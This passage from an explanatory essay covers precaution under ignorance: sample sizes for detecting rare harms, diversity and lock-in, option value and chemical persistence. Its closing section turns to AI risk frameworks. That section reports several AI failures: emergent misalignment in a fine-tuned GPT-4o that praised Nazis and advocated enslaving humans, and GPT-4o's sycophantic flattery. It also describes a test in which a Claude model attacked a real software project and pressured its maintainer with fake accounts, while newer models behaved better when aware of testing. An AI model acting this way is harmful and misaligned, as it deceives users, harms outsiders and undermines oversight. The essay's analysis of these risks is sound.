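Harm to people's health is harder to detect than a change in a gas, because people fall ill for many reasons. Suppose a disease strikes 1 person in 10,000, and a chemical doubles that to 2 in 10,000. A researcher wants to compare exposed people with unexposed people. By convention, the researcher accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, which means reporting a difference when the chemical does nothing. The researcher also wants 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. For a rare disease, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

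n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of disease, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The result is:

7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The researcher needs so many people because the illness is rare. With 235,000 people in each group, the researcher would expect about 24 cases among the unexposed and 47 among the exposed. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 8, so a difference of 23 is large enough to stand out.

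With only 10,000 people in each group, the researcher would expect one case in one group and two in the other, and would have less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting the doubling. A finding of "no significant increase" would then be a false negative, a failure to detect a real effect, and would provide almost no evidence of safety.

The task is easier if a national register has already established the normal rate of the disease. The researcher then needs to study only the exposed group, and about 100,000 people are enough. Ten of them would normally fall ill, so 20 cases would be a strong signal.

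The rarity of the disease also matters. Suppose a chemical gives an extra 1 in 10,000 people some disease, and 30,000 people have been exposed to it, so there are three extra cases. If the disease normally affects 1 in 10,000, doctors expect three cases and see six. Six or more would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so nobody would pay much attention. If the disease normally affects 1 in 10 million, doctors expect 0.003 cases and see three. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 220 million, so the same number of extra cases would alert them. Eight patients were enough to expose DES because their disease was so rare.

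Clusters of cases still require some caution, because doctors see many diseases in many towns and some strange clusters will occur by chance. But a cluster with odds of 1 in 220 million would be hard to dismiss as chance even if doctors had checked a million combinations of disease and town.

### False alarms and missed harms

*In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, attributes delays partly to the "conservative nature" of environmental and health science. The usual statistical conventions support this, since researchers who follow them accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm but a 20 per cent chance of missing a real doubling of risk. The chance of missing it is often far higher, because keeping it to 20 per cent can require 235,000 people in each group, and few studies can recruit that many.

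Researchers can miss fewer hazards without recruiting more people if they accept more false alarms. In the study above, accepting a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm would cut the chance of missing the doubling from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. But testing 1,000 harmless chemicals this way would raise about 200 false alarms instead of 50. Researchers need more data to reduce both kinds of error at once.

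The agency argues that the two errors are not equally serious. Officials can lift a precaution once research shows that it was unnecessary, and society loses only the benefits it missed in the meantime, but nobody can undo the spread of a persistent chemical. The argument is strong for chemicals like PCBs but weaker for medicines, because delaying them can also lead to deaths.

The agency also observes that hazards tend to turn out worse than people first thought, which it calls "harm expansion". PCBs stopped eagles from breeding, and scientists later found that they also damage children's nervous systems. Researchers knew that lead lowers children's intelligence before they learned that it also causes heart disease in adults. A study large enough to detect the first known harm may be too small, or too short, to detect the others. The agency's examples can't show how often this happens, though,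 because its editors chose hazards that had proved serious.

### Late, doubtful and confusing results

Counting sick people is a slow way to find a hazard. If a disease takes 30 years to appear and sales of the product that causes it double every ten years, sales will have grown eightfold by the time the first cases appear. Measuring chemicals in blood or milk gives an earlier but less informative warning. Long before anyone could have counted cases of a disease, the Stockholm chemists could show that PBDEs were accumulating, but they could not say whether PBDEs would cause a disease, or which one.

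People may also doubt a measurement because it is so unusual. Instruments do fail, so scientists need a way to reject impossible readings, but a real and unprecedented change can look just like a fault. NASA's software, for example, flagged the lowest ozone values over Antarctica as possible errors. The best protection is to keep suspect readings and compare them with readings from another instrument. Montzka and colleagues could be confident about CFC-11 partly because three separate measuring systems had recorded the same slowdown.

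More research does not always make a decision easier either. Intensive study of why bird populations had crashed around the North American Great Lakes kept suggesting new possible causes. In Canada, the fish stocks in a mathematical model became less predictable as scientists added more data about how the species affect one another. The European Environment Agency admits that such cases seriously challenge the idea that research is always precautionary. The wider uncertainty may have been more accurate than the earlier confidence, but it also gave opponents of action a reason to wait.

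The agency recommends that an assessment state in advance the exact question the research should answer, how long the answer will take, who will pay, and whether officials will reduce the hazard before or after the results arrive. A British committee on antibiotics in farming did this in the late 1960s, but nobody followed up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

### New rules and threatened records

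*Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* requires the European Environment Agency to set up an early warning system for chemicals by 2 January 2027. The agency must collect signals from national warning systems, other EU agencies, scientific papers and tests of people's blood and other tissues. A signal can be an identified risk or merely "an uncertainty in the data" that might lead to one. The first annual report is due by 2 July 2027. After each report, public authorities have nine months to consider acting on it, and must justify any decision not to act.

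Other parts of the law create or collect new data:

- The European Chemicals Agency will run an observatory for chemicals that need extra scrutiny. Novelty is one reason for choosing them.
- From November 2027, companies must notify the agency of safety studies when they commission them, which will make it harder to hide an unwelcome result.
- By January 2030, EU agencies must commission a study of chemicals in people's bodies that covers every member state.

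The law should help most with institutional ignorance. If a similar system had existed when oil companies adopted MTBE, the engine specialists might have learned what the water chemists knew. The duty to justify inaction is also a sensible response to the many warnings officials have ignored. The law will help less with harms nobody has discovered. The Chemicals Agency may pay for studies of emerging risks, but not for studies "with a predominant research objective", and the survey of chemicals in people's bodies will happen only once unless the EU decides to repeat it. A single survey can't reveal a trend the way the frozen milk did.

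In the United States, monitoring has come under threat. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed to stop funding the NOAA laboratories that make the measurements at Mauna Loa, although NOAA has continued to report on the ozone layer since then. If those laboratories closed, reopening them later would not recover the air measurements missed in between. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its research office, whose scientists had built one of the public databases that chemists use in non-target screening.

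## Do diversity, flexibility and reversibility protect against the unknown?

Monitoring reveals an unforeseen harm only once it has begun. Its severity then depends on how many people are using the product and how quickly they can stop. The European Environment Agency therefore recommends several competing technologies for each human need. Its editors argue that surprises will then be smaller than they were with asbestos, PCBs and CFCs, each of which came close to a worldwide monopoly. They compare this diversity to insurance, which also doesn't require anyone to know what will go wrong.

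### A measure of diversity

How much protection diversity offers depends on what counts as diverse, since five brands of the same solvent would offer little. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, breaks diversity down into variety (the number of kinds of thing in a system), balance (how evenly those kinds share it) and disparity (how much they differ). Twenty species of beetle have more variety than ten species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but Stirling would call the ten more diverse because they differ more from each other.

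Stirling combines the three properties in an index:

D = the sum, over every pair of options, of d × p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two options in the pair, and d is the distance between them, which can run from 0 for identical options to 1 for very different ones. With invented distances, two ways of generating electricity compare like this:

| Energy mix | Share of each | Distance between each pair | Calculation | D |
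|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal, lignite, oil, gas | 1/4 | 0.2 | 6 pairs × 0.2 × 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.075 |
| Coal, nuclear, wind | 1/3 | 0.9 | 3 pairs × 0.9 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 0.30 |

The second mix scores four times as high with one fuel fewer. If coal supplied 90 per cent of it and the others 5 per cent each, the score would fall to 0.08, hardly better than the fossil fuels. Nobody can raise the score by relabelling one fuel as two, because the distance between identical options is zero. (Some researchers count every pair twice, as in *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?*, which doubles all the scores but leaves their order unchanged.)

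Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objects that the index does not specify how much weight to give variety and balance. Stirling accepts that no weighting is uniquely right, and lets users raise the distances and the shares to different powers. If both powers are zero, the index only counts pairs, and the four fossil fuels score higher, by six to three. Stirling therefore offers the index as a way to compare people's assumptions rather than as an objective measurement.

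The differences between options are harder to judge when the danger is unknown. An energy planner can judge how far two fuels differ in origin, price or equipment, but protection against a surprise depends on whether they share a hidden hazard, which nobody can judge in advance. Even a known hazard can carry over to a substitute. Manufacturers replacing asbestos turned first to other fibrous minerals. According to the European Environment Agency, some of these had fibres of similar size and proved to carry essentially similar, though much lower, risks.

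### Five technologies instead of one

Imagine that every technology has a 10 per cent chance of some hidden hazard, and that these hazards are independent. A country that relies on one technology has a 10 per cent chance of trouble. If it divides the work equally among five, the chances are:

- at least one is hazardous: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent
- all five are hazardous: 0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

The country is now about four times as likely to get a nasty surprise, but it will almost certainly have something safe to fall back on. Whether it should expect less harm in total depends on how harm grows with use. Say that a hazardous technology does 100 units of harm when the whole country uses it:

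| How harm grows with use | Harm from one hazardous technology at a fifth of full use | Expected harm with one technology | Expected harm with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| With the square of use | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Any use does the full damage | 100 | 10 | 50 |

A solvent that gives each exposed worker the same small chance of cancer belongs in the top row. Diversity leaves the expected number of cancers unchanged but makes a catastrophe much less likely, since harm now reaches the full 100 units only if all five solvents are harmful. A river that can break down a little waste but not a lot is closer to the middle row, where diversity cuts the expected harm by four fifths.

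The bottom row applies to hazards that can multiply. A few escaped animals can found an invasive population, and one infected carcass can spread a disease through cattle feed. Five such technologies give the country five chances of disaster. Expected harm rises fivefold if each would damage something different, and to 41 if they would all destroy the same thing, which can be lost only once. For such hazards, a government would do better to allow no technology, or to allow one and contain it well. The European Environment Agency's claim that diversity makes surprises smaller is sound for most chemicals but wrong for organisms that can spread on their own.

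This result also depends heavily on the assumption that the hazards are independent. If each technology still has a 10 per cent chance of being hazardous, but half of that chance comes from a feature that all five share, such as fibres of a certain size, the chance that all five are hazardous rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20. Adding one truly different technology therefore protects better against losing every option at once than adding several similar ones.

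Diversity can also make harm easier to detect. If everybody uses the same product, researchers have no unexposed people to compare with the exposed ones, and a slow rise in a common disease may be attributed to chance. In a country that uses five products, researchers can compare the users of each. The groups are smaller, though, so researchers could still miss a rare effect.

### Why technologies become hard to change

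An alternative is useful only if people can still switch to it. The difficulty of switching is the second half of David Collingridge's dilemma about new technologies. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in his 1980 book, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

The cost of switching back affects how much evidence an official needs to justify a ban. A factory that has just adopted Solvent K might return to its old fluid for $10,000. Twenty years later, its machines work only with Solvent K, the makers of the old fluid have closed, and changing costs $200,000. If continued use would do $500,000 of harm per factory, a ban in the first year is worth its cost once the probability of that harm passes 2 per cent, but after twenty years the probability has to pass 40 per cent. Researchers will have learned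 more by then, but their evidence may not be strong enough to meet the higher threshold.

Collingridge called this process entrenchment, and economists study a closely related one called lock-in. As more typists learn the QWERTY keyboard, manufacturers have more reason to make it, which gives new typists more reason to learn it. Stirling also mentions VHS tapes and light-water reactors, the most common type of nuclear reactor. A small early lead, sometimes due to chance, can be enough for a design to win even if it isn't the best or the safest.

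Forecasts can have the same effect. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners expect demand to grow and, fearing a shortage, build large power stations. Plentiful electricity encourages people to use more of it, so demand grows as forecast. Planners then conclude that efficiency measures or smaller stations would have been the riskier choice.

Collingridge looked for signs of inflexibility that could be seen before any harm was known: long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, the Space Shuttle and big irrigation schemes in developing countries. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to discover and correct. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he recommended low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves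 wrong. Small units help with this, but they do not guarantee diversity, since a country could replace a million identical boilers one at a time, but they may all have the same fault.

Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining who should count as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain any influence over it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that Collingridge's dilemma has been less disabling in practice than his starkest statements suggest. The article says many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, by burning fuel or giving off known pollutants, so regulators can foresee those harms. It also counts civil aviation as a success, because engineers built several layers of protection into a small range of standard designs.

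These are fair points about known hazards, but the article puts newly discovered mechanisms of harm among the cases that remain difficult. Engineers can add a backup for a part they expect to fail, but they cannot design one for an effect nobody has imagined. The dilemma is therefore most severe in what Stirling calls ignorance.

Some historical evidence suggests that it is easier to stop using a harmful product or practice when alternatives have survived. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its spray cans in 1977, eight years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Swedish farmers who knew how to keep animals healthy without routine antibiotics cut their use before the law required it. But nobody has compared a large set of diverse industries with a large set of near monopolies, so the evidence for this plausible idea remains anecdotal.

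### What is waiting worth?

It can be worth delaying a choice that will be hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed how to put a value on the delay. This is the same Kenneth Arrow whose theorem Stirling uses in his argument about ambiguity.

Consider a technology that brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 40 per cent chance that it will also do harm of 40 in the second period, and everyone will learn whether it is harmful just before that period begins. The average results are:

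| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 + 10 − 0.4 × 40 | 4 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is safe | 0 + 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Adopt now, and stop if it is harmful | 10 + 0.6 × 10 | 16 |

An official who overlooked the coming news would adopt at once, because that brings 4 on average, while never adopting brings nothing and adopting in the second period without the news would lose 6. The news makes waiting worth 6, and economists call this the quasi-option value. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the table uses plain averages. But being able to stop is worth 10 more than waiting.

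The same reasoning applies to businesses. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found value in postponing investments that a company cannot recover, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their idea relates to the environmental one. The reasoning can also count against precaution because, as the OECD points out, the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. If a new rule would make factories buy filters they cannot resell, the government has a reason to learn more before imposing it.

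The calculation assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Anthony Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable when a laboratory test is due to finish next year, but many harms show up only in use. If nobody would learn anything by waiting, waiting is worth nothing in this example, and adopting, which is worth 4, is better.

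A trial can solve that problem. Let 5 per cent of the market adopt the technology, with no way back, while everyone else waits for the result:

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.9

This is almost as good as waiting for free information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise finds that some conclusions change when people can choose partial development instead of all or nothing. But the trial has to be large and long enough to reveal the harm. A five-year trial of DES could not have revealed the cancers that appeared in patients' daughters 15 to 20 years later.

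The 40 per cent figure also depends on somebody having a particular harm in mind. If nobody does, the best available figure may be a rough rate of past surprises, such as the 3 per cent from the invented record of 200 chemicals. With the harm still at 40, irreversible adoption is worth 20 − 0.03 × 40 = 18.8, and waiting is worth 0.97 × 10 = 9.7. Waiting would be better only if the harm exceeded about 343, which is about 34 times the gain from one period.

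Adoption with a way to stop is worth 10 + 0.97 × 10 = 19.7, slightly more than irreversible adoption. If the unknown harm could be 1,000, irreversible adoption loses 10 on average, while reversible adoption still gains 19.7. The mere possibility of a surprise is therefore a good reason to pay for the ability to withdraw a useful technology, and to pay much more if the harm could be enormous, but it is seldom a good reason to postpone adoption. This reasoning assumes that somebody notices the danger in time and that the harm ends when use ends.

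### Persistence, accumulation, spread and novelty

People can stop using a technology and still be unable to undo its effects. Stirling therefore asks separately how reversible a technology's effects are and how flexible the commitments behind it are. Traffic noise ends when the traffic does, but people in a city built around cars cannot easily stop driving. By contrast, factories could stop making CFCs within years, but the gases already in the air will last for decades. A developer also cannot recall the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once other people have copied them.

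Persistence is the easiest of these properties to measure. If factories release 1,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and it lasts a week on average, the environment holds about 19 tonnes at any time. If it lasts 50 years on average, the amount climbs towards 50,000 tonnes, and half of that remains 35 years after the last release.

Exposure also increases when a chemical accumulates in living things. If every animal carries ten times the concentration in its food, the concentration rises 10,000-fold over four steps of a food chain. When the chemical also spreads around the world, more species are exposed to it, and scientists have no clean region for comparison. If a substance is new, people have had less time to notice any harm it causes, though it may be no more dangerous than an old one.

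Gee, writing for the European Environment Agency, lists these properties among the grounds for precaution and describes novelty as a low ratio of knowledge to ignorance. Governments can raise that ratio but have spent little to do so. Of €28.5 billion in EU funding for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over about two decades, only about 3 per cent went to research on possible hazards.

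None of these four properties is evidence of harm. Sand is persistent and found everywhere, and most of it does nothing to anybody. The properties indicate how much damage a hazard would do if there were one, and how long it would last. That is enough to affect a decision. Take two chemicals, each with a 3 per cent chance of a hidden harm that reaches $10 million a year before anyone discovers it. After a ban, the harm from a short-lived chemical stops almost immediately. If the other chemical lasts 50 years on average and its harm shrinks along with the amount left, it will do another $500 million of damage:

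0.03 × $10 million × 50 = $15 million

A regulator should therefore accept up to $15 million in extra costs to choose the short-lived chemical, even with no idea what the harm might be. The unknown harms of the two options no longer cancel out here, which is the best answer to the objection that ignorance gives no reason to prefer either option.

The agency's editors expected that screening out chemicals that persist and accumulate would make future surprises smaller, and they noted that Swedish policy already used these two properties as stand-ins for unknown effects. In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (2019), the chemist Ian Cousins and colleagues went further and proposed that regulators restrict very persistent chemicals even without evidence that they are toxic or build up in animals. They argued that continual releases raise the concentration year after year,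 so harmful effects become more likely, and that nobody can reverse the pollution quickly when those effects appear.

Their proposal would cover substances that a test for accumulation misses, such as trifluoroacetic acid, which forms when some of the gases that replaced CFCs break down. It lasts almost indefinitely in water but builds up very little in animals. The European Union has moved part of the way. Its 2023 hazard classes include chemicals that are very persistent and very mobile in water, whether or not anyone has found them toxic, but the classification requires a warning label and does not ban them.

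A rule based on persistence alone would be too strict if it applied to every material. People want pipes, window panes and electrical insulation to last, and products that decay sooner have to be replaced sooner. A short-lived substitute may also be more toxic while it lasts. The rule makes most sense for chemicals that escape in ordinary use, such as propellants, fabric sprays and firefighting foams, and for uses where a substitute costs little. In the example above, a substitute would be worth buying at $5 million but not at $100 million, unless the hidden harm could be much larger than $10 million a year.

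### What does the protection cost?

Diversity usually means relying partly on technologies that look worse. Stirling's *On the Economics and Measurement of Diversity* repeats the economist Martin Weitzman's warning that there are "no free lunches for diversity". Producers lose economies of scale, and buyers and regulators have more products to understand.

The loss of scale can be large. In many industries, unit costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If they fall by 20 per cent, five technologies that share output equally will each have had about 2.3 fewer doublings than a single technology producing the same total, so their unit costs will be about 68 per cent higher.

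Stirling's study mentions the relative failure of the varied American nuclear reactor designs compared with the standardised French ones. But standardisation later caused problems for France. In late 2021 its main electricity company, EDF, found unexpected cracks in the pipes of one reactor and had to shut others of similar design to inspect them. Partly for that reason, French nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than thirty years.

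Stirling's 2007 paper includes a way to set such costs against the benefits. The total value of a mix is the average performance of its parts plus the diversity score multiplied by δ (delta), a number for how much someone values diversity. Suppose technology A performs at 10, technology B performs at 8, and the distance between them is 1. If p is A's share, the total is:

10 × p + 8 × (1 − p) + δ × p × (1 − p)

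When δ is 2 or below, the best choice is to use only A. The best share for A falls to 75 per cent when δ is 4 and to 55 per cent when δ is 20. The formula does not determine δ. In effect, δ expresses how much ignorance a person thinks there is, so people will choose a higher value the more they suspect that the performance figures leave something out.

Since nobody can prove that a value for δ is wrong, diversity is also a convenient argument for anyone selling a weak product. Stirling gives the example of the British nuclear industry around 1990, when the government was privatising electricity. Supporters of any technology that is not already dominant can claim that it adds diversity, so it should be compared with other options that would add as much for less money.

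Delaying a new technology also does harm, even when the technology has no hidden dangers. Known harm from Solvent K leads to 1,000 lost working days a year, compared with 1,500 from the older fluid. If a regulator waits ten years for more evidence and Solvent K turns out to have no other harms, the delay will have led to 5,000 extra lost days. Leaving half of the work with the older fluid would lead to 250 more lost days a year than switching entirely to Solvent K. It would also keep the makers of the older fluid in business, so the other factories could switch to it when the calves downstream stopped growing.

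## What do unknown unknowns mean for the risk assessment of advanced AI?

Companies that build the most capable AI models start their risk assessments from a list of harms, much as the regulator did with Solvent K. But a degreasing fluid has one use, whereas the same AI model may write software, advise a patient and draft a lease within an hour, so nobody can complete the list by studying what the product is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate such general-purpose models. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

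### How safety frameworks work

At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A safety framework is a company's own policy for preventing its models from contributing to a catastrophe. It usually works like this:

1. The company chooses a few severe harms, such as a biological attack.
2. It writes a threat model for each one, describing who or what could cause the harm and by which steps.
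3. It sets a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a model could make those steps much easier.
4. It tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
5. If one has, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back.

Many policies also specify when to run the tests, for example during training, before release and afterwards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

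*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of twelve frameworks covered only two to four kinds of harm, usually weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. A model that stays below every threshold has passed tests only for the harms its framework covers, just as Solvent K had passed its tests only for factory workers.

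OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for adding a harm to the list they test for, such as being plausible, measurable and severe. The criteria keep testers from investigating every feared harm, but nobody can show that an unimagined harm is plausible, let alone measure it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves AI that acts or copies itself autonomously off its list, partly because research on the danger is immature. That reasoning treats a lack of knowledge as grounds for not acting, which is the opposite of the Rio Declaration's position.

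### Do companies look for harms that are not on the list?

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the published text of the twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results.

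The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. On commitments to identify previously unknown risks, nine companies scored 0 and the other three scored 10 per cent or less. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly, might reveal new dangers. Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the companies described a process for finding new kinds of harm before release.

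These scores measure what companies commit to do rather than what they do. Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because its framework did not commit the company to continue. SaferAI also developed the rating criteria itself and had helped G42 to write its framework. Scores were higher on a separate criterion, looking for new risks after release, where Meta and Cohere each got 50 per cent. But Meta's process for adding new risks starts only when a model could carry out one of the listed threat scenarios from beginning to end, by which time a listed danger would already be acute.

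OpenAI has shown that a stronger commitment is possible. An early version of its framework called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a team effort to identify new ones. The later version that the researchers scored omitted that commitment.

Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives these versions and grades:

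| Company | Latest framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | B− |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | C− |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | D |

Seven outside experts graded each company's overall approach to risk, so Anthropic's B− does not show whether it now commits to looking for unlisted harms. OpenAI and xAI had not changed their texts since the SaferAI study, so its low scores still apply to them.

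### What the law requires

The European Union requires more than this under its AI Act, which obliges makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess, similar to the companies' usual four. But signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, using sources such as scientific papers, past incidents and interviews with experts and the public. Their tests must include open-ended ones that could reveal unexpected behaviour.

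This duty requires companies to look beyond the standard list, though they could meet it with little effort. The code's broadest headings, which include public health, safety and "society as a whole", cover almost any harm, so they do not help a tester decide what to look for. The open-ended tests are meant to improve understanding of risks the company has already identified, so they may not extend far beyond those risks. The code does not specify how much searching is enough. Companies can also decline to sign it, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

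California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which excludes risks nobody could have foreseen. The European courts limited precaution similarly when they ruled out purely hypothetical risks as grounds for it.

### AI dangers in the four states

Every state of incomplete knowledge has examples in AI:

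| Danger | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers a request for advice on self-harm | Close to risk | Testers can count how often it happens |
| A terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon | Strict uncertainty | There is no record of similar attacks from which to take a rate |
| People grow attached to AI companions | Ambiguity | Some see comfort where others see harm |
| Training on one bad habit corrupts a model's behaviour in general (before its discovery) | Ignorance | Nobody was looking for it |

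The first row allows a simple calculation. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying how often a model fails a test by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of test requests about self-harm. In a large collection of real conversations, about 1 query in 2,000 concerned self-harm:

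0.022 × 0.0005 = about 1 in 90,000 queries

Even this is only the rate of bad answers, not the number of people injured, and it may be wrong for a service with younger or more distressed users.

### Are the worst dangers already named?

A sceptic could accept that frameworks miss unlisted harms and still think this matters little, because the gravest dangers of AI were identified long ago. I. J. Good, who published the method for estimating how often new types of incident will appear, wrote in 1965 about the problem of controlling a machine cleverer than any person, and novelists had thought of it earlier. Human extinction is also on the list, and it is hard to imagine an unlisted harm that would be much worse. On this view, the main difficulties are strict uncertainty about how likely these disasters are and ambiguity about how much danger is worth accepting for progress.

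The sceptic is right about the outcomes, but testers test for particular routes to an outcome, not for the outcome itself. "Loss of control" is useful to them only when somebody describes how control might be lost, and there may be routes that nobody has described.

Suppose the listed routes to some disaster have a combined probability of 1 per cent, and the unlisted routes 0.2 per cent. Good safeguards then cut the danger from the listed routes by nine tenths:

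- before: 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 per cent, of which unlisted routes are a sixth
- after: 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 per cent, of which unlisted routes are two thirds

At first the developer should work on the listed routes. As it reduces the danger from these, a larger share of what remains comes from routes missing from the threat models. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a developer who reports only the 0.1 per cent leaves out most of the remaining danger.

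Plenty of evidence also shows that companies neglect dangers they have identified, as asbestos manufacturers did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This also weakens protection against unlisted harms, because a pause is one of the few responses that work without anyone knowing what would have gone wrong.

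### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues describe training GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful. Some recommended that AI should enslave humans, and others admired Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

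In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. That copy behaved normally on other subjects. The flawed code was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seems to depend on the assistant appearing to deceive the user.

The researchers found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler. Such a survey is much better evidence of surprise than asking people afterwards, when any result can seem obvious. But because the respondents were judging results already written down for them, their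 answers show that the effect seemed very unlikely, not that nobody had thought of it.

Researchers had worried for decades about AI that turns against people, but they had not anticipated that it could happen through emergent misalignment. A careful company that suspected flaws in its training data would have checked whether the model now wrote insecure code, but would have had no particular reason to ask it about dictators. The Antarctic ozone hole was also a known harm that arose in an unexpected way. Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could study it, and in 2025 a team at OpenAI restored a model's normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples.

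### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

This behaviour, called sycophancy, was already well known. Researchers at Anthropic had published a study of it in 2023, and OpenAI had written guidelines telling its models to avoid it. Yet OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the new version felt slightly off, but the company released it because its measured scores were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. One cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people may well give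 for agreement as much as for accuracy.

This harm was listed and misjudged, and much of the failure was institutional. The people who wrote the guidelines knew what to avoid, but nobody had made avoiding it a condition of release. Some of what Wynne calls indeterminacy was also involved. OpenAI wrote that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery can do great damage to someone who is thinking of giving up their medication, though it does little to someone who wants a recipe, and no test of the model alone could have shown how many people would be at such risk.

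### The British test that reached a real project

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

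When the institute replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. Its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

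An AI attacking outsiders' software was already a clearly listed danger, and the institute was testing for the skills involved. People misjudged how likely the model was to use those skills on a real target and how well the test would contain it. Fukushima is the closest of the historical cases, because its engineers also planned for the right hazard but with defences that were too weak. The fake accounts may have been harder to predict, but running the test without internet access would have prevented them and the other steps without anyone having to predict them.

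### Starting from the system instead of the harm

Of the three episodes, a longer list of threat models might have helped only with emergent misalignment, and researchers have proposed several ways of lengthening the list. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers build scenarios linking each cause to a harm, then estimate each scenario's likelihood and severity. Whether this can reveal an unlisted harm depends on where the analyst starts.

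In a fault tree, the analyst starts from a named disaster and works backwards to its causes, so the disaster must already be on the list. Other techniques are more open-ended because they start from the system and work forwards. One of them, system-theoretic process analysis, treats the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. For every instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller:

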